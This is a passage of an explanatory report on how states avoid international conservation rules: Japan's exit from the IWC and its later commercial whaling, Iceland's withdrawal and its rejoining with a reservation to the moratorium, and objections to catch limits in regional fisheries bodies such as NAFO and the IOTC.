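Japan had also tried to change the rules from within the IWC. In 2006 the commission adopted a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, by thirty-three votes to thirty-two with one abstention. The declaration was only a recommendation, and the vote fell far short of the three-quarters majority Japan needed to change the rules. Bowman treats it as a possible turning point, but by the following year new members had shifted the balance of votes back against Japan.

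At the IWC's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018, Japan proposed a package called "The Way Forward of the IWC". It would have created a committee on sustainable whaling, allowed the commission to set catch limits for abundant stocks, and lowered the voting threshold for some amendments. The members rejected it by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions.

Japan announced on 26 December 2018 that it would leave and resume commercial whaling, according to *Whaling Affairs*, the Fisheries Agency of Japan's index of its whaling documents. It gave formal notice the same day. Under Article XI, notice after 1 January would have kept Japan in the Convention for another year. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and the whalers went to sea the next day. Japan has not rejoined, unlike Iceland, which left in 1992 and later returned with a reservation.

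The government also limited the new hunt to Japan's territorial sea and its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. This ended Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, which had begun more than eighty years earlier and had paused only during the Second World War and its immediate aftermath.

Japan had legal reasons to limit its whaling to its own waters. Outside the Convention it could no longer rely on Article VIII, so a hunt in the Antarctic would have faced strong objections under the law of the sea. CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, was also a problem because it treats bringing a protected species ashore from the high seas as a form of trade. Japan has no reservation for North Pacific sei whales, and in October 2018 a CITES committee found that its landings of them broke the treaty. Whales caught in a country's own waters do not raise this problem unless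 they are exported.

### Catches before and after

The table compares the last research plans with the commercial hunt. The quotas come from the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*, and the catches from the Japanese government's *Japan's Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans in the fiscal year 2025*.

| Whales | Yearly plan before the exit | 2025 quota | 2025 catch | 2026 quota |
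|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 333 | none | 0 | none |
| North Pacific minke | 170 | 144 | 88 | 145 |
| Bryde's | 0 | 153 | 143 | 153 |
| Sei | 134 | 56 | 35 | 56 |
| Fin | 0 | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| Total | 637 | 413 | 326 | 412 |

Japan now kills about half as many whales as it planned to kill each year before it left the commission. The end of the Antarctic hunt accounts for the whole reduction. In the North Pacific, the 2025 catch was slightly larger than the 304 whales in the old research plan, and it included two species that the plan did not.

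The figures for 2026 are partial. IFAW, an animal welfare group, reported that the whalers took their first minke whales of the season off Hokkaido in early April. The broadcaster KBC reported in *世界唯一の捕鯨母船「関鯨丸」博多港初入港* (2026) that the factory ship Kangei Maru had caught seventy whales, including Bryde's and fin whales, on the voyage before it visited the port of Hakata in August.

Like Norway, Japan calculates its catch limits with the IWC's Revised Management Procedure, and it recalculates them at least every six years. For 2025 to 2030, it raised the sei whale limit from 25 to 56 and lowered the Bryde's whale limit from 187 to 154. It subtracts whales that die in fishing nets from the catch limits to set its quotas, so the minke quota for 2026 is 145 although the catch limit is 167. Unlike Norway, Japan does not appear to carry over unused quota. Its whalers caught 21 fewer sei whales than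 the quota allowed in 2025, but the quota for 2026 stayed at 56.

Japan added fin whales, the second-largest whale species, to the species it hunts commercially on 31 July 2024. ThePrint reported that the government justified this by saying that whales are an important food resource and that the country should pass on its traditional food culture. It also reported that Japan caught 294 whales in 2023 and that whale consumption peaked in the early 1960s.

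*Australia opposes all forms of commercial whaling*, a statement by Australia's environment department, DCCEEW, says the country is "deeply disappointed" and notes that the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists fin whales as vulnerable to extinction. IFAW says their status in Japanese waters is unknown. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan estimates that 19,299 fin whales live in the western North Pacific, so the catch limit of 60 is about 0.3 per cent of that population. The limits for the other three species are below 1 per cent of theirs.

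These claims are compatible. A species can be vulnerable worldwide and still number in the thousands in one region, and an estimate for the western North Pacific does not show how many fin whales live in Japan's zone. At these rates the hunt is unlikely to deplete a stock quickly if the estimates are roughly right and scientists have drawn the stock boundaries correctly. Japan asked a panel of foreign scientists, all members of the IWC's Scientific Committee, to check the fin whale limit. The panel recommended a new review within four years, and Japan has scheduled it for 2027. But Japan chose the reviewers and set the limit itself, and because it left the Convention, no commission can vote to lower the limit.

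### Duties that still bind Japan

Leaving the Whaling Convention did not release Japan from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it ratified in 1996. Three duties matter most for whaling:

- In its own zone, Japan must use the best scientific evidence available and prevent overexploitation from endangering the stocks (Article 61).
- It must cooperate to conserve marine mammals and, for whales, "work through the appropriate international organizations" for their conservation, management and study (Article 65).
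- Article 120 extends the duty in Article 65 to the high seas.

It is unclear how much Article 65 requires. It does not name the IWC or expressly require membership, and the plural "organizations" suggests that other bodies may count, but "work through" seems to require more than sending reports. The more Japan keeps decisions about catches to itself, the harder it is to argue that it manages whales through an organisation.

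In *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*, the Fisheries Agency of Japan says the country still reports its catches to the IWC's Scientific Committee and gives notice before it changes a limit. Japan also charters the ship for a joint survey of North Pacific whales that has run since 2010, and it still counts whales in the Antarctic without killing them. Japan does cooperate on science, but the IWC has no say over its catch.

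A court may never settle the question. The law of the sea convention makes dispute settlement compulsory, but a coastal state need not accept it for disputes over its rights to the living resources in its own zone. Japan reduced the risk of another case like Australia's by moving the hunt into its own waters.

### How Japan and its critics describe the exit

Japan presents its departure as a return to the original purpose of the Whaling Convention, which was to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. By Japan's account, the IWC changed from managing whaling to banning it regardless of the state of the stocks. Sumi made the same complaint thirty years before Japan left. Like Norway in 1982, he argued that the moratorium lacked the scientific basis that Article V requires.

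Critics say Japan left when it could no longer get its way. The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily has been among the harshest. *Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls the present hunt illegal and contrasts it with the Japanese prime minister's appeals to the rule of law at sea. In the newspaper's Chinese edition, *高谈海洋“生态”的日本，为何跟鲸鱼过不去？* (宦, 2026) links the exit directly to the 2014 judgment. It also claims that Japan killed more than 20,000 whales in the name of research by 2019, but gives no source. The planned catches add up to more than that, but JARPA II caught far fewer whales than planned, so the true total may be lower.

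The claim that Japan's whaling is illegal is hard to support as it stands. The moratorium stopped binding Japan on 30 June 2019, and no international court has ruled on the hunt since then. Critics would have to show that Japan is violating the law of the sea or another treaty, and their best argument is probably the duty to work through international organisations.

The argument that the 2014 judgment led Japan to leave is only partly convincing. Japan stayed in the IWC for just over five more years and designed two new research programmes to meet the Court's test. Its defeat in Florianópolis was the immediate trigger for leaving. But the judgment had made research whaling harder to defend and smaller in scale, so Japan had less to lose by leaving. Australia still opposes Japan's commercial hunt, but now counts a Southern Ocean free of whaling among its achievements through the IWC.

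## How did Iceland escape the moratorium by leaving and rejoining?

Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982 but did not object within the deadline, so the zero catch limits bound it. It left the Whaling Convention in 1992 and applied to return in 2001 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), which contains the moratorium. The IWC rejected it twice before admitting it by one vote in October 2002. Icelandic whalers have hunted commercially in some years since 2006, and in 2026 they killed 93 fin whales. The government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that may end the hunt permanently.

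### Leaving in 1992

Iceland was one of the Convention's earliest members. It ratified in March 1947, according to *Status of Whaling Convention*, the list that the United States keeps as depositary (the government that receives members' formal documents).

The moratorium paragraph provided for a review by 1990, and Iceland grew frustrated when no new catch limits followed. The IWC rejected Iceland's proposals for limits in 1990 and 1991, as Davies (2011) recounts in *Iceland and European Union Accession*. On 27 December 1991 the government announced it would leave, five days before the yearly cut-off for giving notice. The fisheries minister called the IWC "no longer a viable forum" for managing whales in the region.

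In April 1992 Iceland, Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO), a rival to the IWC that favours sustainable hunting. Iceland's withdrawal from the IWC took effect on 30 June, so the moratorium no longer bound it, but its whalers did not resume commercial hunting. By 1994 Iceland was saying that it hoped to resume in 1995 and would rejoin the IWC first. Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, presumed that Iceland would then object to the moratorium.

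Iceland had reasons to rejoin even though it was already free to hunt. Davies argues that leaving had weakened both Iceland's international voice and the pro-whaling side. Rejoining probably also helped Iceland show that it was meeting its duty under the law of the sea to work through international organisations, though NAMMCO might have been enough.

### Three attempts to return

A state joins the Convention by depositing an instrument of adherence with the United States. Iceland did so in June 2001, in May 2002 and on 10 October 2002, each time with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). The May 2002 vote below comes from Davies, and the other votes come from the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* and *2002 Special Meeting*.

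| Meeting | Question | For | Against | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, July 2001 | Can the IWC decide the reservation's legal status? | 19 | 18 | 1 absent |
| London, July 2001 | Should it refuse the reservation? | 19 | 0 | 3 abstained, 16 refused to vote |
| London, July 2001 | Should Iceland attend only as an observer? | 18 | 16 | 3 abstained, 1 absent |
| Shimonoseki, May 2002 | Does the 2001 refusal still stand? | 25 | 20 | |
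| Cambridge, October 2002 | Is Iceland a member? | 19 | 18 | |

Iceland's admission mattered for the balance of votes in the commission as well as for its own catch. The Independent reported from Shimonoseki that admitting Iceland would have brought the pro-whaling countries close to the simple majority needed for changes such as secret ballots. They were still far from the three-quarters majority needed to end the moratorium.

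The IWC had called the Cambridge meeting mainly to settle catch limits for the bowhead whales that indigenous people hunt in Alaska and Chukotka. According to Davies, the formal motion on Iceland was that the chairman was not bound by the 2001 decisions. Iceland voted on the motion, and without its vote the result would have been a tie.

Iceland's side had twenty votes in May and nineteen in October, including its own. It won in October because the opposing vote fell from twenty-five to eighteen. The totals do not show how many opponents stayed away and how many changed their minds.

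### The terms of the reservation

The October instrument combined the reservation with several promises:

- Iceland would authorise no commercial whaling before 2006.
- After that, it would authorise none while the IWC was making progress on the Revised Management Scheme, a planned set of rules on inspection and observers to accompany the IWC's formula for catch limits.
- The second promise would lapse if the IWC completed the scheme but did not lift the moratorium "within reasonable time".
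- Iceland would never authorise commercial whaling without a sound scientific basis and effective management and enforcement.

The promises delayed the hunt but gave other governments little control over it. The instrument did not say who would judge whether the talks were making progress, so in practice Iceland could decide for itself. In 2006 the IWC acknowledged that the talks had reached an impasse, and late that year Iceland announced that it would resume commercial whaling.

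### Could a returning state make a reservation?

The Whaling Convention neither permits nor forbids reservations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may therefore make one unless it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Iceland's opponents argued that the reservation amounted to a late objection. Portugal pointed out that Iceland had been a party in 1982 and could have objected within ninety days. Chile also called the reservation untimely. Both statements appear in *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. On this view, a state that rejoins with a reservation regains an exemption it had forfeited, which defeats the purpose of the deadline in Article V.

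Iceland's supporters answered that it was joining like any other state. In its *Statement by Iceland*, the government argued that under Article X a state becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument, and that the United States only had to inform the other members. Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner, Daven Joseph, said in Scoop's *Members Question International IWC's Future* that the London vote was illegal because membership required no vote.

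The convention's text favours Iceland, since neither Article V nor Article X distinguishes a returning state from a new one. Iceland's withdrawal was lawful, so by 2001 it had no obligation under the moratorium to evade. But its opponents have the better argument about how the system is meant to work. Iceland had ninety days to object to the moratorium and did not, whereas a state joining for the first time never had a chance to object to older measures.

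Several governments also argued, less convincingly, that the reservation defeated the Convention's object and purpose. Germany called the moratorium an essential part of the Convention, but the Convention operated for more than thirty years without one, and its stated purpose includes the orderly development of the whaling industry. Norway and Russia are also exempt from paragraph 10(e), and their membership is not in doubt.

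### Who decides whether a reservation stands?

Under the Vienna Convention's general rule, each existing party decides for itself whether to accept a reservation, and a party that does not object within a year counts as accepting it. Article 20(3) makes an exception for treaties that establish an international organisation, requiring the organisation's competent organ to accept the reservation unless the treaty provides otherwise. The exception is needed because a commission has to know who may vote, and it cannot count a state as a member for some governments but not for others.

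The exception seems to fit the Whaling Convention, with the IWC as the competent organ. The Vienna Convention does not formally govern the case, because it covers only treaties concluded after it took effect. *Blocking of Iceland's Effort to Join Whaling Convention* (2002) notes that the United States has also not ratified it. Davies thinks the Vienna Convention's rules on reservations are arguably part of customary law, which would make them binding anyway.

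The arguments about the IWC's authority changed once the votes went the other way. In 2001 Iceland's opponents insisted that the IWC could decide the matter, while Norway's commissioner said the IWC had acted "without any legal grounds". In March 2003 Norway relied on Article 20(3) to argue that the Cambridge decision bound every member and that individual objections had no legal consequence. Norway's argument treats a vote on membership as acceptance of the reservation. Iceland's instrument supports that reading because it includes the reservation as an integral part, so the IWC could hardly accept Iceland's membership without accepting the reservation.

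Nineteen governments nevertheless objected individually between November 2002 and June 2003.

| Position on the Convention's force between the objector and Iceland | Governments |
|---|---|
| Not in force | Italy, Mexico, New Zealand |
| In force despite the objection | Australia, Germany, Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, United States |
| No position recorded | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Finland, France, Monaco, Peru, San Marino, United Kingdom |

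Most of these objections changed little. Under Article 21(3) of the Vienna Convention, if a government objects to a reservation but does not oppose the treaty's entry into force with the reserving state, the disputed provision does not apply between the two. Iceland wanted that result for paragraph 10(e). Italy, Mexico and New Zealand did oppose the treaty's entry into force with Iceland, but they could not remove it from a commission that had accepted it as a member.

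Sweden tried to avoid this result by declaring that the whole Convention applied to Iceland "without Iceland benefiting from its reservation". Iceland replied in June 2003 that this had no foundation in international law. Sweden's position separated Iceland's consent to the Convention from the condition Iceland had attached to it, which the integral-part clause was presumably there to prevent. If the reservation was invalid and Iceland's membership was therefore invalid too, the moratorium still would not bind Iceland. Its opponents could therefore exclude Iceland, but they had no reliable way to admit it and hold it to the zero catch limits.

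### Whaling since 2006

Iceland began killing minke whales for research in 2003, while its promise to delay commercial whaling was still in force. The Icelandic Ministry of Fisheries stressed that the hunt had nothing to do with the reservation. That was legally correct, since special permits for research whaling are open to every member.

Recent commercial catches have depended heavily on demand. Nature World News' *Fin Whaling Ban Decision By Iceland Minister Implemented Until Aug 31* (2023) reports that whalers caught nothing in 2019 or 2020 and one minke whale in 2021, and attributes this to the pandemic and weak demand. In 2022, the company Hvalur killed 148 fin whales. Almost all the fin whale meat goes to Japan.

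The fisheries minister then suspended the 2023 hunt until 31 August. In a document from Stjórnarráð Íslands, the government offices, the ministry defended its use of official assessments of how those 148 whales had died. Hivert (2026) reported in *The return of whale hunting in Iceland stirs public debate* that Hvalur left its 2024 and 2025 quotas unused because it lacked buyers.

Iceland, like Norway and Japan, bases its catch limits on the IWC's Revised Management Procedure. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Whaling advice in 2026* recommended a catch of at most 150 fin whales, 28 per cent fewer than before, and 168 minke whales. The fin whale figure included a precautionary cut of 20 per cent while scientists reviewed new population estimates. The government adopted both numbers as quotas, according to Brussels Signal's *Iceland resumes whale hunt after two-year pause* (2026).

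Hvalur caught 93 fin whales before the season ended on 20 September. Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026) reports that bad weather kept Hvalur's boats in port for about 25 of the 94 days. Skessuhorn's *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026) adds that 34 of the 150 whales in the company's official quota had to come from waters east of Iceland, too far away to tow them to the whaling station. That left 116 it could catch, and it took 80 per cent of them.

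### The planned ban

On 9 September 2026 the government announced on its website that it would submit a whaling bill in February. Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026) quoted it as saying the bill would include "a permanent ban on whaling". A later version, AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026), reported only that the government was considering several options and paying particular attention to a permanent ban.

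In *Tollum hótað vegna hvalveiða sem verða bannaðar* (2026), Sæmundsdóttir soon reported a firmer commitment: the industries minister intended to propose a ban in the bill, citing trade interests and animal welfare. Her newsroom's sources said that American officials had threatened tariffs on Icelandic goods over whaling and that European Union states had also made threats. If so, Iceland faces the kind of pressure that the United States once put on Norway and Japan.

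The governing parties have a majority in parliament, but the bill may still fail. Hvalur's chief executive, Kristján Loftsson, said earlier bills had "ended in nothing" (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*). One from October 2023 never became law. A conservation group commissioned a poll in which 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling, a third supported it and 26 per cent were neutral.

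Hvalur also holds a five-year licence that a caretaker government issued in December 2024. The licence allows hunting only within the catch limits that the minister sets, according to *Fylgirit með skýrslu starfshóps um lagaumgjörð hvalveiða* (Atvinnuvegaráðuneytið, 2025), an annex to the industries ministry's review of whaling law.

A whaling ban under Icelandic law would not by itself cancel Iceland's reservation to the moratorium. Unless the government also withdrew the reservation, a later parliament could repeal the ban and allow whaling again without asking the IWC.

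### The lesson for drafters

A deadline for objections does little to bind a state that can leave and rejoin on better terms. The Whaling Convention sets no minimum time that a state must stay out before rejoining, so a government could deposit a new instrument of adherence with a reservation the day after its withdrawal takes effect.

Iceland's return was much slower. It spent ten years without a vote, needed three applications and did not resume commercial whaling until fourteen years after it left. But the resistance to its return came from the other members and depended on who turned up to vote. A state with more allies, or one whose absence would hurt the commission more, might return much sooner.

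After the Cambridge vote, campaigners warned in Scoop's *Iceland's membership of International Whaling Commission threatens whales conservation* that other countries could copy Iceland. None has so far. Iceland's is the only reservation in the Dutch database that applies to a paragraph of the Schedule. Japan could try the same thing, but the IWC rejected its reform plan and might well refuse. Drafters who want the deadline to hold would also have to regulate re-entry, for example by requiring a returning state to accept every measure that bound it when it left.

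## How have states used objections in regional fisheries bodies?

States have often used objections in regional fisheries bodies to escape limits on their own catch. In the north-west Atlantic, the European Community lodged 48 objections between 1985 and 1991, and a dispute over another in 1995 ended with Canada seizing a Spanish trawler. In the Indian Ocean, objections left three rules on yellowfin tuna in force at once, and four members had no catch limit.

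### How sixteen bodies decide

A regional fisheries body is an organisation of states that sets binding rules for fishing in a sea area or for certain species. Sixteen fall under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which covers fish that straddle the edge of national waters or migrate over long distances. Eight of these bodies decide by consensus, and the other eight can decide by majority. The table shows the position in early 2024 and mostly follows Schatz (2024), *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures*.

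| Body | Decision rule | Objections? | Conditions, apart from a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Arctic Ocean; central Bering Sea; Inter-American tropical tuna; Norwegian-Russian; southern bluefin tuna; southern Indian Ocean | Consensus | No | |
| Antarctic | Consensus | Yes | None |
| South-east Atlantic | Consensus | Yes | Reasons; optional expert panel |
| Atlantic tunas | Two-thirds, or a simple majority for some proposals | Yes | A small minority must confirm its objections |
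| Indian Ocean tuna | Two-thirds | Yes | None |
| North-east Atlantic | Two-thirds | Yes | None |
| Mediterranean | Two-thirds | Yes | Reasons |
| North-west Atlantic | Two-thirds | Yes | Reasons and alternative measures; optional panel |
| North Pacific | Three-quarters | Yes | Reasons and an equivalent measure; the commission can review both |
| South Pacific | Three-quarters | Yes | Reasons and an equivalent measure; automatic review panel |
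| Western and central Pacific tuna | Consensus on catch limits, three-quarters on most other measures | No | An outvoted or absent member can ask a panel to review the measure |

Schatz lists a two-thirds majority for the North Pacific, but the table follows *The misuse of objections and the impact on sustainable fisheries management* (2023), a campaign paper by Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF that compares several of the treaties. Members of the north-east Atlantic commission agreed on an amendment in 2004, and members of the Atlantic tuna commission agreed on one in 2019. Both would require objectors to give reasons and adopt alternative measures, but neither had entered into force by early 2024.

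Nine of the sixteen bodies allow objections, and seven of those decide by majority vote. In the other two, no member can be outvoted, but the objection procedure still helps governments that missed a meeting or later decide their delegates agreed to too much.

The initial deadline for objecting ranges from 50 days in the north-east Atlantic to six months for Atlantic tunas. A first objection usually gives the other members more time to object, as it does under the Whaling Convention. *Decision-making in Regional Fishery Bodies or Arrangements* (Swan 2004), a review for FAO, found that objections could delay a measure by about 100 days to eight months or more, depending on the body.

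The Atlantic tuna commission has an unusual extra step in its objection procedure. If fewer than a quarter of its members object, each objection lapses unless the member that made it confirms it within sixty days. This gives a government that objected mainly in protest a chance to drop its objection.

A member can generally object even if it voted for the measure. In the Indian Ocean, the secretariat accepted an objection from Yemen when Yemen had lost its vote because of unpaid contributions. But Schatz points out that, oddly, states that agree to follow a body's rules without joining it have no right to object.

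### The European Community in the north-west Atlantic

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) sets catch limits for waters beyond Canada's 200-mile zone. Some stocks live on both sides of the zone's boundary, so foreign fleets just outside it can catch fish that Canada has chosen not to catch.

Spain and Portugal brought large distant-water fleets with them when they joined the European Community in 1986. Those fleets had lost fishing grounds around the world as coastal states claimed 200-mile zones, and Spain's received few opportunities in Community waters. The Community objected to NAFO quotas and set itself higher ones. *Canada, the European Union and Regional Fisheries Management in the North Atlantic*, by Franckx, Van den Bossche and VanderZwaag, cites a count of 48 objections from Canada's pleadings in a later court case. Canada had an interest in making the Community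 look bad, but NAFO's members received notice of every objection, so a false count would have been easy to expose.

The worst dispute concerned Greenland halibut, a flatfish also known as turbot. By Canada's figures, the Spanish catch rose from 13 tonnes in 1989 to more than 40,000 tonnes in 1994. For 1995, NAFO set a total allowable catch of 27,000 tonnes and divided it among its members. The European Community objected and set its own quota at 69 per cent of the total. The tonnages below are calculated from the percentages.

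| Share of the 1995 total | Per cent | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's quota | 60.37 | 16,300 |
| The Community's quota | 12.59 | 3,400 |
| Other members, mainly Russia and Japan | 27.04 | 7,300 |
| The Community's own claim | 69 | 18,630 |
| The Community's quota after the settlement | about 19 | about 5,000 |

The Community accepted the total limit of 27,000 tonnes and rejected only its share. But if it had caught everything it claimed and the other members had used their full quotas, the catch would have reached about 42,000 tonnes, more than 50 percent over the limit. An objection to a share can therefore damage a stock as much as an objection to the total limit.

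Canada had been preparing for a confrontation since the previous year. On 10 May 1994 it changed its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, excluding disputes over its conservation measures against vessels in NAFO waters. Two days later its parliament authorised enforcement against certain foreign vessels beyond the 200-mile limit. On 3 March 1995 the government issued regulations banning Spanish and Portuguese vessels from fishing for Greenland halibut there.

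Canadian officers boarded the Spanish trawler Estai on 9 March, seized the ship and arrested its master. They released him three days later on bail of 8,000 Canadian dollars, and the ship on 15 March against a bond of 500,000 dollars.

Canada and the Community settled in April. Canada agreed to repeal the rules aimed at Spanish and Portuguese vessels from 1 May. Both sides agreed to put independent observers on all their vessels in NAFO waters and to propose stricter enforcement to the other members. Misreporting by Spanish and Portuguese crews had been one of Canada's main complaints. The Community's quota for 1995 became about 19 per cent of the total, which was one and a half times the share it had rejected but little more than a quarter of what it had claimed.

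Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice on 28 March 1995. In December 1998 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction because of the exclusion Canada had added ten months before the seizure, so it never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful. Japan added a similar exclusion in 2015, only after losing its whaling case.

The Estai's owners and captain also lost in Canada, where the Federal Court of Appeal in 2007 reversed a trial judge's award of damages. It found that parliament had meant Canada to enforce its rules whether or not NAFO's members had agreed on conservation measures. Spanish fishing companies also sued the Community's own institutions, arguing among other things that the Community should have objected to the total allowable catch as well. The European Court of First Instance rejected this. It reasoned that a limit that protects the stock also serves fishermen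 in the long term, and that earlier catches gave the companies no right to expect the same quota in future.

The objection freed the Community from its NAFO quota, so Canada had to rely on its own legislation to justify the arrest. The Community ended up with a larger share, but it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the objection and how much from both sides' wish to end the confrontation. NAFO's members later reformed the procedure, and objectors must now give reasons.

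### Leaving a measure already in force

A member normally has to object before a measure takes effect. The treaties of NAFO and the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission also contain non-acceptance clauses, which let a member opt out of a measure that already binds it without leaving the organisation.

NAFO's clause is Article XIV(4), which the paper by Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF reproduces. It works as follows:

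1. The measure must have been in force for at least a year.
2. A member then notifies NAFO that it does not intend to be bound.
3. If it does not withdraw the notice, the measure stops binding it one year after NAFO receives the notice.
4. Once one member is out, any other member can leave too, with effect from the day NAFO receives its notice.

A member that uses the clause must give reasons and describe its alternative measures, just as an objector must. The first member to leave a measure must wait at least two years after it took effect, so the clause is of little use against a one-year quota but matters for standing rules, such as those on fishing gear or inspection. The clause's last step serves the same purpose as the extra time the Whaling Convention gives later objectors.

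The Whaling Convention has no such clause, which had large consequences for Iceland and Japan. The moratorium took effect in February 1983. Under a clause like NAFO's, Iceland could have given notice in February 1984 and stopped being bound a year later, before the zero catch limits applied. It would not have needed to leave the IWC and then struggle to rejoin. Japan, which had withdrawn its objection, could also have given notice and become exempt again a year later.

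A non-acceptance clause thus makes it less important to object on time and weakens any promise to withdraw an objection. But it also gives the other members a year's warning and a chance to negotiate, and it may keep a state from leaving the organisation.

### Three rules for one tuna stock

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC), which has twenty-nine members, adopted a series of plans to rebuild its yellowfin tuna stock after a 2015 assessment found that the stock was overfished. India objected to the 2019 plan. IOTC (2022) lists objections to the 2021 replacement from India, Indonesia, Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia. Indonesia has since accepted the 2021 plan, but the other five have not.

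The table shows the result for 2026, with limits from IOTC (2025).

| Plan in force | Members | Catch limit for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 plan | 24 members | 324,479 tonnes in total |
| 2019 plan | Iran | 32,623 tonnes |
| 2019 plan | Madagascar, Oman, Somalia | None |
| 2018 plan | India | None |

The old plans remain in force for objectors because an objection exempts a member from the whole of a new measure, including the clause that replaces the old one. FAO's legal office advised the IOTC that each measure is a separate legal instrument, so the previous version still binds a member that objects to the new one. IOTC (2026) repeats this advice in a history of its members' objections.

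An objection also does not carry over to later measures. India had objected to the 2019 plan, but it had to object again by the 2021 deadline to stay out of the new plan.

This fallback prevents a gap in the law, but it protects the fish only if the old measure was strict. The 2018 plan covers vessels at least 24 metres long and smaller ones that fish outside their own country's exclusive economic zone. India has no vessels of either kind that fish for tuna, so the plan binds India without limiting its catch. The 2019 plan was also weak. In its 2021 proposal for a replacement, *On an interim plan for rebuilding the Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna stock*, the European Union complained that only nine members had limits under the 2019 plan and that catches had risen by more than 5 per cent from 2014/15 levels.

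The same process has made the shark rules even more complicated. In 2025, India and Somalia objected to a new measure that replaced five older ones. All five still bind Somalia, but only four bind India because it objected to the other in 2013.

### Catches against the limits

The 2021 plan was meant to hold the total yellowfin catch to about 401,000 tonnes. The Global Tuna Alliance, a group of companies that buy and sell tuna, warned that the catch could reach 465,214 tonnes if six objectors kept fishing at their 2019 levels, as SeafoodSource's *Concerns emerge that IOTC yellowfin tuna agreement could flop* reports. The alliance put the catch of the members bound by the plan at 300,829 tonnes, according to FiskerForum, a fishing news site. The difference between these figures suggests that the objectors accounted for about a third of the catch.

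Members reported a catch of 489,742 tonnes in 2024 (IOTC, 2026), 16 per cent more than the 421,000 tonnes that scientists considered the largest sustainable catch. The national limits for 2026, including Iran's, total only about 357,000 tonnes.

Objections explain only part of the excess. IPNLF, a foundation that promotes pole-and-line fishing, blames the objections in its *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th Session* but also says that the plans never required large enough cuts. Some members that accepted the 2021 plan also caught too much. China's limit for 2025 was minus 2,423 tonnes, apparently because the plan deducts earlier overfishing from later limits.

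It is also unclear how much harm the excess has done. Scientists estimated the sustainable catch at 403,000 tonnes in 2021, later lowered the estimate to 349,000, and then raised it to 421,000 in 2024. The 2024 assessment found that the stock was no longer overfished, although scientists had doubts about some of the data. They still expect the stock to shrink if catches stay above the sustainable level.

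### The 2026 yellowfin limits

In May 2026 the IOTC tried to bring every member under a single measure, adopting new limits by twenty-one votes to one, with four abstentions. IOTC's *On establishing interim catch limits for yellowfin tuna* sets the total allowable catch at 436,867 tonnes a year for 2027 and 2028, above the top of the scientists' range for the sustainable catch, 430,000 tonnes. IPNLF says many negotiators mainly wanted a system that covered all catches and that every member would accept, so the high total was probably partly a concession to win members' acceptance.

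States that had objected earlier received concessions. Iran's limit rose to 42,000 tonnes. Oman received a limit of 25,000 tonnes, has until the end of 2031 to reduce its catch to that level, and may register a second supply vessel. The president of a European tuna industry group welcomed the return of "key objecting parties" and said Oman had promised to withdraw its objection to a separate measure on fish aggregating devices, the floating objects that fleets use to attract tuna (FiskerForum).

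The measure also contains four provisions aimed at members that object:

- Other members may not make or renew agreements to charter fishing vessels to or from an objector.
- They may not transfer part of their catch limits to an objector.
- As far as possible, they must not export their tuna vessels to an objector.
- If the objectors' limits add up to 15 per cent or more of the total allowable catch, the measure does not take effect for anyone.

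The first three provisions work even though the measure does not bind an objector, because they restrict the other members. They matter most to coastal states that want to build up a fleet with foreign vessels. Without them, India, Oman and Somalia would have had little reason to accept the new limits, since each could object and follow an old plan instead that does not limit its catch.

India objected anyway in July. In its letter, published as IOTC's *Objection de l’Inde aux Résolutions CTOI 26/01 et 26/02* (2026), India complains that its limit of 25,000 tonnes is more than 6,000 tonnes, or about a fifth, below its 2024 catch, while most other major fishing members received limits above theirs. It adds that its fleet consists mainly of small boats that support poor coastal communities. India has a point about the lack of a clear formula for setting limits, since the IOTC has spent more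 than fifteen years trying to agree on one. But the objection leaves India with no limit, which is hard to reconcile with its stated support for limits based on science.

Somalia objected to the yellowfin limits and three other measures. It argues in its letter (IOTC, *Objection de la Somalie*, 2026) that its waters are the richest in yellowfin of any national zone in the Indian Ocean, and that its limit of 5,000 tonnes reflects bargaining power rather than science. It also protests that the restrictions on charters and vessel exports punish states for using a right that the treaty gives them. Somalia remains free to object, but the restrictions seem designed to deter objections, and they hurt a state with a small fleet more than one that already has enough boats.

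Japan, which had once used objections to continue whaling, urged restraint in a letter that IOTC (2026) circulated in August. It accepted that members have a right to object but warned that using it would "discourage compromise in future negotiations". Oman's conduct supports the warning. *Oman seeks review of Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna catch limits* (Oman Observer, 2026) reported on 22 November that Oman had formally objected, despite the concessions it had won in May.

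India's objection had extended the deadline for objections by sixty days, to 18 November (IOTC 2026). The limits of India, Oman and Somalia add up to 55,000 tonnes, or 12.6 per cent of the total. The measure fails if objectors' limits reach about 65,500 tonnes, so these three could not block it by themselves, but one more objector with a limit of about 10,500 tonnes could have blocked it. If no other member objected in time, the measure took effect on 18 November for the members that had not objected.

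### How often members object

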